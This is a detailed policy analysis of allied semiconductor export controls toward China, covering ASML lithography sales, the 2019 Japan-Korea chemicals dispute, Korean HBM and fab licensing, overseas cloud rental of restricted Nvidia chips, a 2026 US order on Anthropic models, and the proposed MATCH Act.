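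China's two main memory chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and Benson and Linafelter also argue that an abrupt end to sales or servicing could raise memory prices further. Prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 as AI data centres bought up supply. They point out that ASML earns much more in China than in the United States, where it made roughly 16 percent of its 2025 revenue. Dutch voters might reasonably ask why their largest technology company should bear so much of the cost of an American policy.

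The Select Committee thinks the restrictions would protect the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States. It wants all the allied toolmakers to share the short-term losses and suggests lower tariffs and joint investment to make agreement easier. It also quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said in November 2022 that excluding China from growth would not greatly change the company's prospects for 2030, because customers would build the fabs elsewhere. KLA's chief executive said much the same.

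These remarks weaken the claim that ASML cannot afford to lose Chinese sales. But Wennink was talking about world demand for chips several years ahead. Subsidised Chinese fabs may buy machines that nobody else would, and if ASML lost those sales, they would not move to other countries.

### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has called further restrictions counterproductive, and Benson and Linafelter agree. They report that in December 2025 China began requiring fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, and they expect new limits on DUV machines to speed up the shift to domestic suppliers. They also think the West loses influence over China each time it stops selling something China needs.

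Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set a target of making immersion DUV machines in China by 2025. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers was growing very fast before the American rules, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. China also came to dominate the market for solar-cell equipment, on which the United States imposed no export controls.

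Allen doesn't conclude that controls have no effect. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American export control applied to YMTC then, so the fear of controls was enough to prompt the campaign. Some of that fear would probably remain even if Washington stopped adding restrictions now.

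Controls can also slow Chinese toolmakers by cutting off foreign help. Until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them critical parts and expert advice. Allen thinks the controls made China more eager to build its own tools but also made it harder to do so, and that the available data aren't enough to tell which effect was larger.

Market figures don't clearly show whether the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. The Select Committee reports that these companies' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, while Allen estimates 9.6 percent for 2023. The growth began before the 2022 rules, and stockpiling of foreign machines in 2023 would have temporarily lowered the Chinese share. A rise after the stockpiling ends would therefore not necessarily be due to the controls.

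Both sides of this debate could accept that while ASML and Tokyo Electron keep selling to China, Chinese fabs have less reason to try unproven domestic machines, and Chinese toolmakers get less practice. Closing the gap between allies' controls would probably reduce China's chip output sooner, but it might also bring Chinese toolmakers more customers.

The committee expects the opposite result from a broad enough ban. If the allies stopped selling China any tools that handle 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size, China would have to replace them all at once, rather than one type at a time as it can under narrower controls. Its toolmakers would also have fewer working fabs to learn from.

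The argument is strongest for lithography, where Benson and Linafelter estimate that Chinese production meets only about 1 percent of the country's needs. It is weaker for other tools, such as those for cleaning and etching, because Chinese toolmakers have made most of their gains outside lithography. How quickly the effect appeared would depend on how long Chinese fabs could run on the machines they already have, including any still in storage.

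## South Korea: the 2019 chemicals dispute and the 2024 memory rule

In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on South Korea, a fellow US ally and Wassenaar member. The dispute had little to do with China, but it produced unusually good data on how firms respond when one ally restricts sales to another.

Japan announced the change on 1 July and applied it three days later to photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a heat-resistant material). Until then, a Japanese supplier could cover many shipments to Korea with one bulk licence. Afterwards, it had to apply for a separate licence for each contract, giving details of the buyer and the product, and METI could refuse.

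According to Makioka and Zhang (2023), Japan's official reason was that it could no longer manage export controls with South Korea on the basis of trust. Japan's trade ministry, METI, also said it had found "inappropriate cases" in Korea's handling of the chemicals, in effect accusing Korea of letting sensitive goods leak. News reports mostly described the move as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to pay compensation for wartime forced labour. Japan considered the issue settled by a 1965 treaty.

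### What the trade data show

A simple comparison of exports before and after July 2019 would mix the effect of the controls with a slump in memory chips and then the pandemic. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used monthly trade figures from January 2018 to May 2021 and a method called difference-in-differences. They asked how Japan's sales of each controlled chemical to Korea changed, compared with its sales of the same chemical to other countries and of related products to Korea. In simplified form, their equation is:

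log of exports = effect of the controls in that quarter + country-month term + product-month term + country-product term + error

The country-month term accounts for anything that affected all the sampled Japanese goods going to Korea in a given month, such as a lockdown. The product-month term does the same for worldwide demand for one chemical, and the country-product term accounts for how much of each product Japan usually exports to each country. The equation's first term applies only to the controlled chemicals going to Korea. For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, it was −3.440. Since e^−3.440 is about 0.032, exports were 3.2 percent of the level the comparison predicted, or 96.8 percent below it.

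| | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Japan's exports to Korea after July 2019 | Other suppliers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Down 96.8% at first, and still depressed in 2021 | United States, Taiwan |
| Photoresist | 88% | No clear change | Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No clear change | None |

Standard significance tests are unreliable when a policy hits only one country and a few products. Makioka and Zhang therefore repeated the estimate 1,000 times, each time treating some other product or destination as the target, and the real fall in hydrogen fluoride trade stood out from these placebo estimates. They also compared hydrogen fluoride with a weighted mix of other trade flows that had moved in step with it before the dispute, and found the same pattern.

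The results for the other two chemicals are less informative than they seem, because Japan controlled only the photoresist used in EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1 percent of its customs category by weight, and only some kinds of polyimide. Sales of the controlled grades could have collapsed without noticeably changing the totals. METI also relaxed the photoresist rule in December 2019 by allowing three-year bulk licences for some transactions.

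Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea remained low for years. In slides that follow the trade to May 2022, Makioka and Zhang (2023) estimate that exports were about 92 percent below the expected level in the second half of 2019, 83 percent below in 2020 and 85 percent below after that. Over the whole period, quantity fell further than value, so the average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold, probably because the shipments that continued were the purest grades. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

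Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, argues that Japan applied no restriction in practice and that the announcement alone made Korean firms change suppliers. This fits the trade figures if METI refused few applications but processed them slowly, since suppliers cannot ship while they wait for approval. Kim's argument also means the study measured the effect of uncertainty as much as that of any ban.

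### How the firms responded

The clearest arbitrage ran through Belgium. Samsung reportedly began buying EUV photoresist from RMQC, a joint venture there between the Japanese firm JSR and the Belgian research centre Imec. RMQC's plant was outside Japan's licensing system. Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose to more than ten times the expected level in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the rise came from a higher price per kilogram rather than greater weight. In 2018 the Belgian product had cost about $5.50 a kilogram, whereas EUV photoresist costs $3,500 to $4,400.

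Some hydrogen fluoride may also have reached Korea through the United States. Japan's exports of it to the United States rose by about 93 percent, and Korea's imports from the United States also rose. In their slides, Makioka and Zhang describe this as consistent with "roundabout" trade, but customs figures can't show whether it was the same material. Korea had bought only about $600,000 worth from the United States in 2018, against $73 million from Japan, so even a large percentage increase would have replaced little of the loss. If a Japanese supplier had hidden a Korean destination from METI, the rerouting would have been evasion rather than arbitrage.

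Japanese firms also seem to have moved some production to Korea, though the evidence is thinner. Makioka and Zhang looked at four suppliers: Morita Chemical, Kanto Denka, Central Glass and Zeon. Their Korean subsidiaries' average sales were 56 percent higher in 2019–21 than in 2016–18, while the parent companies' sales in Japan shrank. The subsidiaries also doubled their capital investment in 2019. But the sales figures cover all products, not just the controlled chemicals, and the subsidiaries were already growing before the dispute. Makioka and Zhang ran no regression on so few firms and call the pattern only suggestive.

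Korean companies took over part of the business. In August 2019 the government named 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years to have them made in Korea. Investment by four Korean chemical firms roughly tripled from 2019 to 2020. In January 2020 the trade ministry announced that one of them, Soulbrain, could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and by September Samsung was using Korean suppliers in part of its production.

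The dispute hurt Japanese suppliers. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a hydrogen fluoride maker, fell 88 percent in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The American company DuPont then announced a photoresist plant in Korea, and the Japanese press worried that more such investments would follow.

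The episode supports ASML's warning that a buyer who loses a supplier will learn to do without it. Korea did so for hydrogen fluoride within about a year. But purifying a chemical is much easier than building a lithography machine, and other countries were free to help Korea. For EUV photoresist, which is harder to make, Korea's quickest solution was to buy from Belgium.

Makioka and Zhang also found that Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China jumped to about eight times the expected level after July 2019, but it is harder to believe that the dispute caused this. They suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix, Korea's two big memory makers, moved some production to their Chinese fabs, where Japanese chemicals were easier to get. But the slides show that these exports were already well above their starting level in the first half of 2019. Samsung had been building a second fab in Xi'an since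 2018 and SK Hynix had just extended its plant in Wuxi, so both companies had machines to install in China regardless of the dispute.

### Korea's own export law

Korea's trade ministry, MOTIE, licenses dual-use items under the Foreign Trade Act of 1987, while separate agencies handle military and nuclear items. Until August 2024, the Act let the ministry control only items agreed by the four international export control regimes, which include Wassenaar. An amendment that month added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Allen and Goldston think this could let Korea adopt controls shared by only a smaller group of countries, as Japan and the Netherlands had done in 2023. By March 2025, Korea had not used the amendment to control advanced chip technology.

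A second law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, is meant to keep Korean know-how from competitors. Companies need the ministry's approval to export any of 76 national core technologies, and the ministry reviews foreign investment in firms that hold them. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of trying to steal secrets reportedly worth $3.2 billion for a Chinese chipmaker. The law can stop a Korean firm from teaching a Chinese one how to make advanced memory, but it was not written to stop Korean firms from selling chips or ordinary machines.

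Trade explains much of the caution. In 2022 about 60 percent of Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, including foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there. According to TrendForce, the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade thinks Japan and the Netherlands can align fully with American controls, but Korea depends too much on chip exports to China to do the same. Japan also depends on China, which bought about half of its chipmaking equipment exports in the first three quarters of 2024, but memory chips are a much larger part of Korea's economy than chipmaking equipment is of Japan's.

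Korea did not join the sanctions on Russia that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In February 2022 BIS extended the FDPR to goods bound for Russia and exempted a group of allies with similar controls, but not Korea. Within days Seoul agreed to adopt similar controls, and in early March BIS added it to the exempt group. The threat worked quickly, but Russia was a minor customer, and most other rich countries were adopting such controls in the same week.

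### The exempt countries

Washington tried the same approach with chipmaking equipment in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains two exemptions for tools that the United States restricts throughout China. A company can ship from one of the countries BIS has named, or from any country that has "equivalent controls" on the same tools. Neither exemption covers companies with a Chinese parent.

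The 33 countries named in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The list omits South Korea, as well as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* presents the exemptions as a reward for countries that align with American policy. That fits Japan and the Netherlands, but Portugal is exempt without having any national controls. BIS explained that the exempt governments belong to the international regimes and have the legal authority to control important tools. Korea also belongs to the regimes, and has arguably had that authority since August 2024. Asia Business Daily explains more convincingly that some exempt countries have little to do with chip equipment, while Korea makes it but had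 not adopted controls at the American level.

Because Korea is not on the list, a Korean toolmaker needs an American licence to ship one of these machines from Korea to China, while a Japanese competitor shipping from Japan needs only a Japanese one. The rule is less strict for other tools going to the Chinese fabs that BIS has singled out on the Entity List. Korea belongs to a wider group of close partners, so its exporters need an American licence for only one category of these tools, and only while Korea has no equivalent control.

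For factories in third countries, the licence requirements depend on the parent company's nationality. If a Dutch and a Korean company each ship etching machines from Singapore to one of those fabs, the Dutch company needs an American licence only for that same category, but the Korean company needs one for nearly every kind of chipmaking tool. BIS was aiming at overseas subsidiaries, and it trusted some home countries more than others.

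Lokmat Times reported that the Korean ministry expected the rule to affect only a few Korean equipment firms. DIGITIMES wrote that Seoul was still discussing its controls with Washington and could gain an exemption by meeting American standards.

If Korea copied the American controls and refused the same sales, its toolmakers would sell no more to China than before. The main change would be that officials in Seoul, not Washington, decided each application. That would matter for sovereignty, and also commercially if Korean officials approved sales that Americans would refuse, but such approvals would reopen the gap between the allies. Korea would also have to take public responsibility for the controls and accept more of the risk of Chinese retaliation.

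Staying outside allies' controls can also bring business. In February 2025 Korea's Trade Security Management Institute, a government body that supports export controls, published reports on the latest Dutch and Japanese restrictions. According to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*, the analysis found that the restrictions would have limited effects on Korea and might create opportunities. Korean toolmakers that replaced Japanese sales to China would be backfilling, but they would first need a licence from Washington for tools that the American rule covers.

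### High-bandwidth memory

The same American rule controlled HBM exports for the first time. BIS targeted HBM because China's own AI processors relied on imports of it, and without fast memory even a good processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The rule covers any stack whose bandwidth, divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second and measures 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of about 7.3. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. BIS used density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

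Allen and Goldston write that Washington applied the FDPR to Korean equipment and HBM because Korea lacked equivalent controls. This is right for equipment, but the exemption for 33 countries covers only equipment. HBM falls under a separate FDPR for advanced computing chips, and a Japanese or Dutch memory maker would have faced the same requirement. Korea therefore had less reason to write its own HBM control, which would not have earned it an exemption.

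The United States refuses most licences for HBM going to Chinese companies but presumes it will approve those for foreign-owned companies in China. The rule also excludes HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, because separate controls apply to the processor. The Korean ministry told companies they could limit the damage by switching to export methods the American rules allowed, and DIGITIMES pointed to packaged HBM as one of them. This would be lawful avoidance, but it would rely on a boundary within American law rather than a difference between allies.

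Samsung had more at stake than SK Hynix. About 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024 went to China, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cites. Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China* reported that SK Hynix expected little immediate harm because it was sending all of its HBM to the United States.

Korea's chip exports to China fell 22.5 percent in January 2025 and 31.8 percent in February, compared with a year earlier. Mobile World Live's *Korea chip sales to China plunge* attributes the decline to the HBM rule, but the rule can't be the whole explanation. February's exports of nearly $4 billion imply a loss of almost $2 billion from a year earlier. At that rate, a year's losses would exceed the 2024 world market for HBM, which was less than $20 billion. Chinese buyers also had four weeks to stock up before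 companies had to comply on 31 December. Sales to other countries made up most of the difference, and Korea's total chip exports fell only 3 percent in February.

### Who licenses the Korean fabs in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. Allen and Goldston report that the two companies invested more than $20 billion in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021. These fabs are in China but belong to companies from an allied country, and they use American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Several governments therefore have a say in what enters them:

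| What a company wants to send | Which government decides |
|---|---|
| American tools and parts, and foreign tools within the reach of American rules | United States |
| Listed tools shipped from the Netherlands or Japan | The Netherlands or Japan |
| Korean national core technology | South Korea |
| HBM from Korea to a buyer in China | United States |

In press reports, "approval" for the Korean fabs usually refers to the American permission. When BIS restricted equipment for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year exemption. A year later it replaced the exemption with validated end-user status, which had no expiry date and let suppliers send approved tools to a named site without applying for a licence each time. The Korean ministry was relying on this status when it said that the October 2023 update would have almost no effect on Korean chipmakers'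 equipment, as Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Industry* reported. The ministry made the same point about the December 2024 rule.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean fabs, effective 31 December, calling the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it intended to license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. At the end of the year it gave both companies approvals covering their tool shipments for 2026, replacing a permission that had no end date with one that Washington can reconsider every year.

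Washington has grounds to keep the Korean-owned fabs in China from becoming more advanced, because they train Chinese engineers and Beijing could one day seize their machines. But memory makers have to upgrade regularly to keep their costs down. If the fabs fall behind, Chinese customers may turn to YMTC and CXMT, the companies the controls are meant to hold back. Samsung and SK Hynix would bear most of that loss, although the Korean government didn't write the rule and can't issue the licences.

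The withdrawal also affects Seoul's decision on whether to adopt equivalent controls. The exemption for equipment would free Korean toolmakers from American licensing on sales from Korea, but Samsung would still need BIS approval to buy American machines for its fab in Xi'an.

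## Renting restricted chips in allied countries, and access to frontier models

Samsung can't use an American machine in its Xi'an fab without physically bringing it into China, which requires Washington's permission. A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them, by renting processors in another country, sending its program and data to them over the internet, and downloading the results. The chips stay where their foreign owner installed them, so the Chinese customer never receives the goods that the export control covers.

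For years BIS held that US export regulations did not cover computing power rented through the cloud. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also held that a foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

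American export law restricted advanced Nvidia processors but not the service of renting them out. A Chinese company that could not legally buy one could therefore rent the same processor from a data centre in Japan or Malaysia. Export law also allowed it to rent one from an American cloud company, so the gap began in American law rather than in a disagreement between allies.

### Tencent and Datasection

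The best-documented case in an allied country is in Japan. In December 2025, Barron's and the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese internet group behind WeChat, was using Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which the US did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Tokyo company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure the year before.

Datasection announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell processors for data centres in Osaka and Sydney, and said that one of the world's largest cloud providers would use them, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, a summary of the Barron's article. Anonymous sources identified the provider as Tencent. Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. According to Benzinga (2025), the Financial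 Times cited people familiar with the matter and identified the chips as B200s in a centre near Osaka. The two newspapers may have spoken to the same people.

The contract's value is less certain. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, reports that Datasection's Tencent-related contracts are worth over $1.2 billion. The contracts, signed through an intermediary, reportedly cover much of the first 15,000 chips. The article places all of those chips in Japan, although its headline also mentions Sydney. If the contracts covered every chip, the price would be about $80,000 each, presumably for several years of use.

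Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, neither confirmed nor denied that Tencent was the customer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The article also quoted a statement, apparently Nvidia's, that export rules allow such clouds "by design" and that winning their business helps maintain American technological leadership.

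None of these accounts alleged that anyone had broken the law. The American ban stopped Chinese companies from owning the chips, and Tencent had only rented them. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, also mentions no violation but records concern among American lawmakers. The Japanese government appears not to have taken a public position. It would have had little legal basis for stopping the deal, since Japan controls services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction, according to Allen and Goldston.

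### Southeast Asia

The sums reported in Southeast Asia are larger, but they mostly concern a different problem, chips reaching China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information has separately put the Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive at more than $7 billion. It had also reported, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, that new restrictions were coming.

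If both figures are right and cover the same deals, more than half of the chips by value went to China, but the figures may well cover different deals. Sending the chips to China without a licence would be smuggling, whereas Datasection's rental was legal. Megaspeed's $12 billion is ten times the value of the reported Tencent contracts, but it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies rent in the region.

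Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese customers rent a good deal. In August 2026, when Washington was considering limits on renting, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted new compliance requirements, particularly for cloud and data centre operators in Southeast Asia. That focus would be odd if few operators there had Chinese customers. But adding up the known deals would not give a total for the region, and the Datasection contracts are still the clearest measure of a single rental.

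### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to manage the worldwide spread of AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. According to the law firm King & Spalding, one exception covered 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Most other countries could receive chips up to a limit, or through data centre operators that BIS had approved. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out.

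These limits would have affected renting indirectly, by leaving the countries they covered with fewer chips to rent to Chinese customers or anyone else. But the limits did not apply to Japan and Australia, both among the 18, where Datasection had its data centres.

The framework also included the first American control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer. BIS restricted only the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers had not published the weights. The exception for the 18 allies and partners covered weights as well as chips.

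Ten of the 27 EU members were among the 18. Poland, Austria and Portugal were among those left out. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement that the rule restricted some member states' access to chips, and they argued that unrestricted sales to Europe were in America's interest too. The split also fitted badly with the single market, because a Polish company that had reached its limit could probably have rented chips in Germany. The rule might therefore have moved data centres from one member state to another without reducing the computing power Europeans could use.

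In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time by industry and by American partners and allies. BIS left the text in its regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". But reporting would be voluntary, and a provider that earns much of its revenue from one Chinese customer has a financial reason not to report it.

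### The November 2026 rule

BIS went much further on 19 November 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS still doesn't class renting as an export, but it controls the delivery of chips to a data centre based on whom the centre will serve.

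According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those whose owners take on such customers after the chips arrive.

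Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 36,000, and about 333 of these chips reach the threshold. If Datasection's 15,000 processors are all B200s, their combined TPP is 540 million, 45 times the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot count two linked sites separately.

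Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that want to keep buying American chips, which probably includes any company new to the business. If Tencent is still its customer, Datasection now needs a US licence to keep a contract that Japanese law allows. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals, so the December 2025 view that the Tencent deal was lawful may be challenged.

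The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption could matter a good deal for Tencent, which runs large social media services. A data centre can use the same processors to rank videos one week and train a language model the next, and BIS would have to rely largely on the data centre's own account of how it was using them.

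A second part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely to leak than in most countries. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American parents are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. A shipment to a Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence, but one to an American company's data centre in Malaysia does not, unless the American company has enough Chinese customers to fall under the first part of the rule. This may well reduce leaks, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Southeast Asia.

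BIS did not exempt allies from the first part of the rule, although it had exempted 33 countries from its equipment rule in 2024. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status for the country in US export control law, and it could put the companies and people involved on the Entity List. An ally could therefore be penalised for allowing a rental that its own law permits, depending largely on what American officials regard as tolerating evasion.

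The rule could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Allied officials who want exemptions may therefore need to persuade people outside BIS, the agency they usually deal with. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), so Congress may press for strict enforcement.

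Neither Japan nor the EU has a comparable rule. The EU's common list covers some advanced chips, but only when they leave the EU. Japanese and EU controls on services do not cover ordinary commercial cloud rentals. If Washington withdrew its rule, or approved most applications under it, a company in Osaka or Frankfurt could generally go back to renting advanced chips to Chinese customers.

### Does renting keep customers dependent?

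The statement that seems to be Nvidia's suggests one argument for allowing rentals. If Chinese companies rent American chips, the money goes to American and allied firms, and Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's processors instead of Huawei's. The chips also stay on allied territory, where their owner can see how many a customer uses and when, and can cut the customer off in a day if the government orders it to. This isn't possible with chips in a Chinese data centre, just as Dutch officials can't switch off an older lithography machine after approving its sale.

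How useful this control is depends on what the customer does with the chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 processors for 100 days to train a model, and the owner cancels the contract on day 101. The company keeps the finished model and can run it on whatever chips it has at home. If the company had been renting the chips to answer its users' questions, the service would stop on the day the owner cancelled. The case for renting is therefore much weaker for training, the use BIS singled out in its November rule.

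The Tencent case also suggests that outsiders may learn very little about who is using rented chips. Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection through a third party, Ishihara would not name the customer, and the public learned of the connection from anonymous sources. Datasection presumably knew who was using its chips, but Japanese law did not require it to tell anyone. A data centre's owner may not know what its customers are computing, and many customers would object if it tried to find out.

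Defenders of renting could answer that these are reasons to require reporting rather than stop the rentals. BIS now requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and some researchers want similar duties on cloud providers as an AI safety measure. If BIS granted licences to operators that reported in detail, it would learn more about Chinese AI projects than if those projects moved to chips in China. But every licence for training would let a Chinese developer keep the resulting model. Chinese companies can also rent abroad while buying from Huawei, so renting may help them through a shortage without making them more dependent in the long run.

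### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Most people use frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, remotely, as Tencent reportedly used Datasection's chips. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two such models, including for users in allied countries.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Saturday the Commerce Department had ordered it to block access by foreign nationals, reportedly because officials had found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched off both models worldwide, for Americans too (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to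 Anthropic's top models*). The company probably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). The shutdown had lasted a little under three weeks. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It also reports that the department never publicly explained the order, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards were the main reason.

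The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it receives no export. The department may have relied on another power, or changed its interpretation for these two models. The Diffusion Framework's control on model weights was still in the regulations, but BIS had said it would not enforce it, and remote users don't receive the weights. The November rule removed that control, so the United States no longer has a specific export control on model weights. The EU and Japan don't appear to have one either.

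Under the Diffusion Framework, developers could have sent even the weights of closed models to Japan, Germany or South Korea under the exception for close partners. The June order reportedly barred foreigners from using the models at all, with no exception for allies. Any Japanese hospital or German software company that had started to rely on Fable 5 that week lost access because of a decision in which its government had no formal say. Supporters of chip rentals count the owner's power to cut off a customer as a safeguard against China, but it worked just as quickly against allies. This gives allied governments a reason to want a developer of their own, or at least a second foreign supplier.

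## The MATCH Act: an American deadline for allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would apply American export law to machines that allied companies build, unless their governments adopt matching controls by a fixed date. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Congress had not passed it by 8 December.

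### The House bill step by step

The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law.

Within 60 days, and every year after, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State must send Congress two lists. The first covers equipment that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot make in high volume at a comparable quality. Some tools go on it automatically, including every immersion DUV machine and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM stacks. The second covers fabs, including Chinese plants that make advanced chips and any facility that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned or controlled. It also covers these companies' affiliates and research partners. Existing foreign-owned fabs are exempt,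 including those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

American officials must immediately ask every "allied supplier country" to adopt a countrywide policy of denial for the listed equipment, and the same policy for anything going to a listed fab, including servicing. Any country that makes listed equipment or its components counts as a supplier, so Germany, the home of Zeiss, would probably qualify alongside the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An ally can also satisfy the bill with other policies that have "the same practical effect". The Dutch could therefore keep a control list that names no country and refuse applications to export to China.

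On day 150 officials must either certify that all the allies have matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. The United States must then claim jurisdiction over listed equipment exported from those countries, either directly or by restricting what toolmakers may do with the American components they already buy. It must also refuse licences for servicing at listed fabs. As drafted, this requirement isn't limited to the countries that failed to match, so if the Netherlands refused, Japanese engineers could fall under an American ban even if Japan had complied.

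Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agree and the allies are taking steps that Washington can verify. Once an ally aligns its rules, officials may lift the American controls on its exports. If they conclude that the ally has since weakened its rules, they must restore the controls within 60 days. The act expires after five years.

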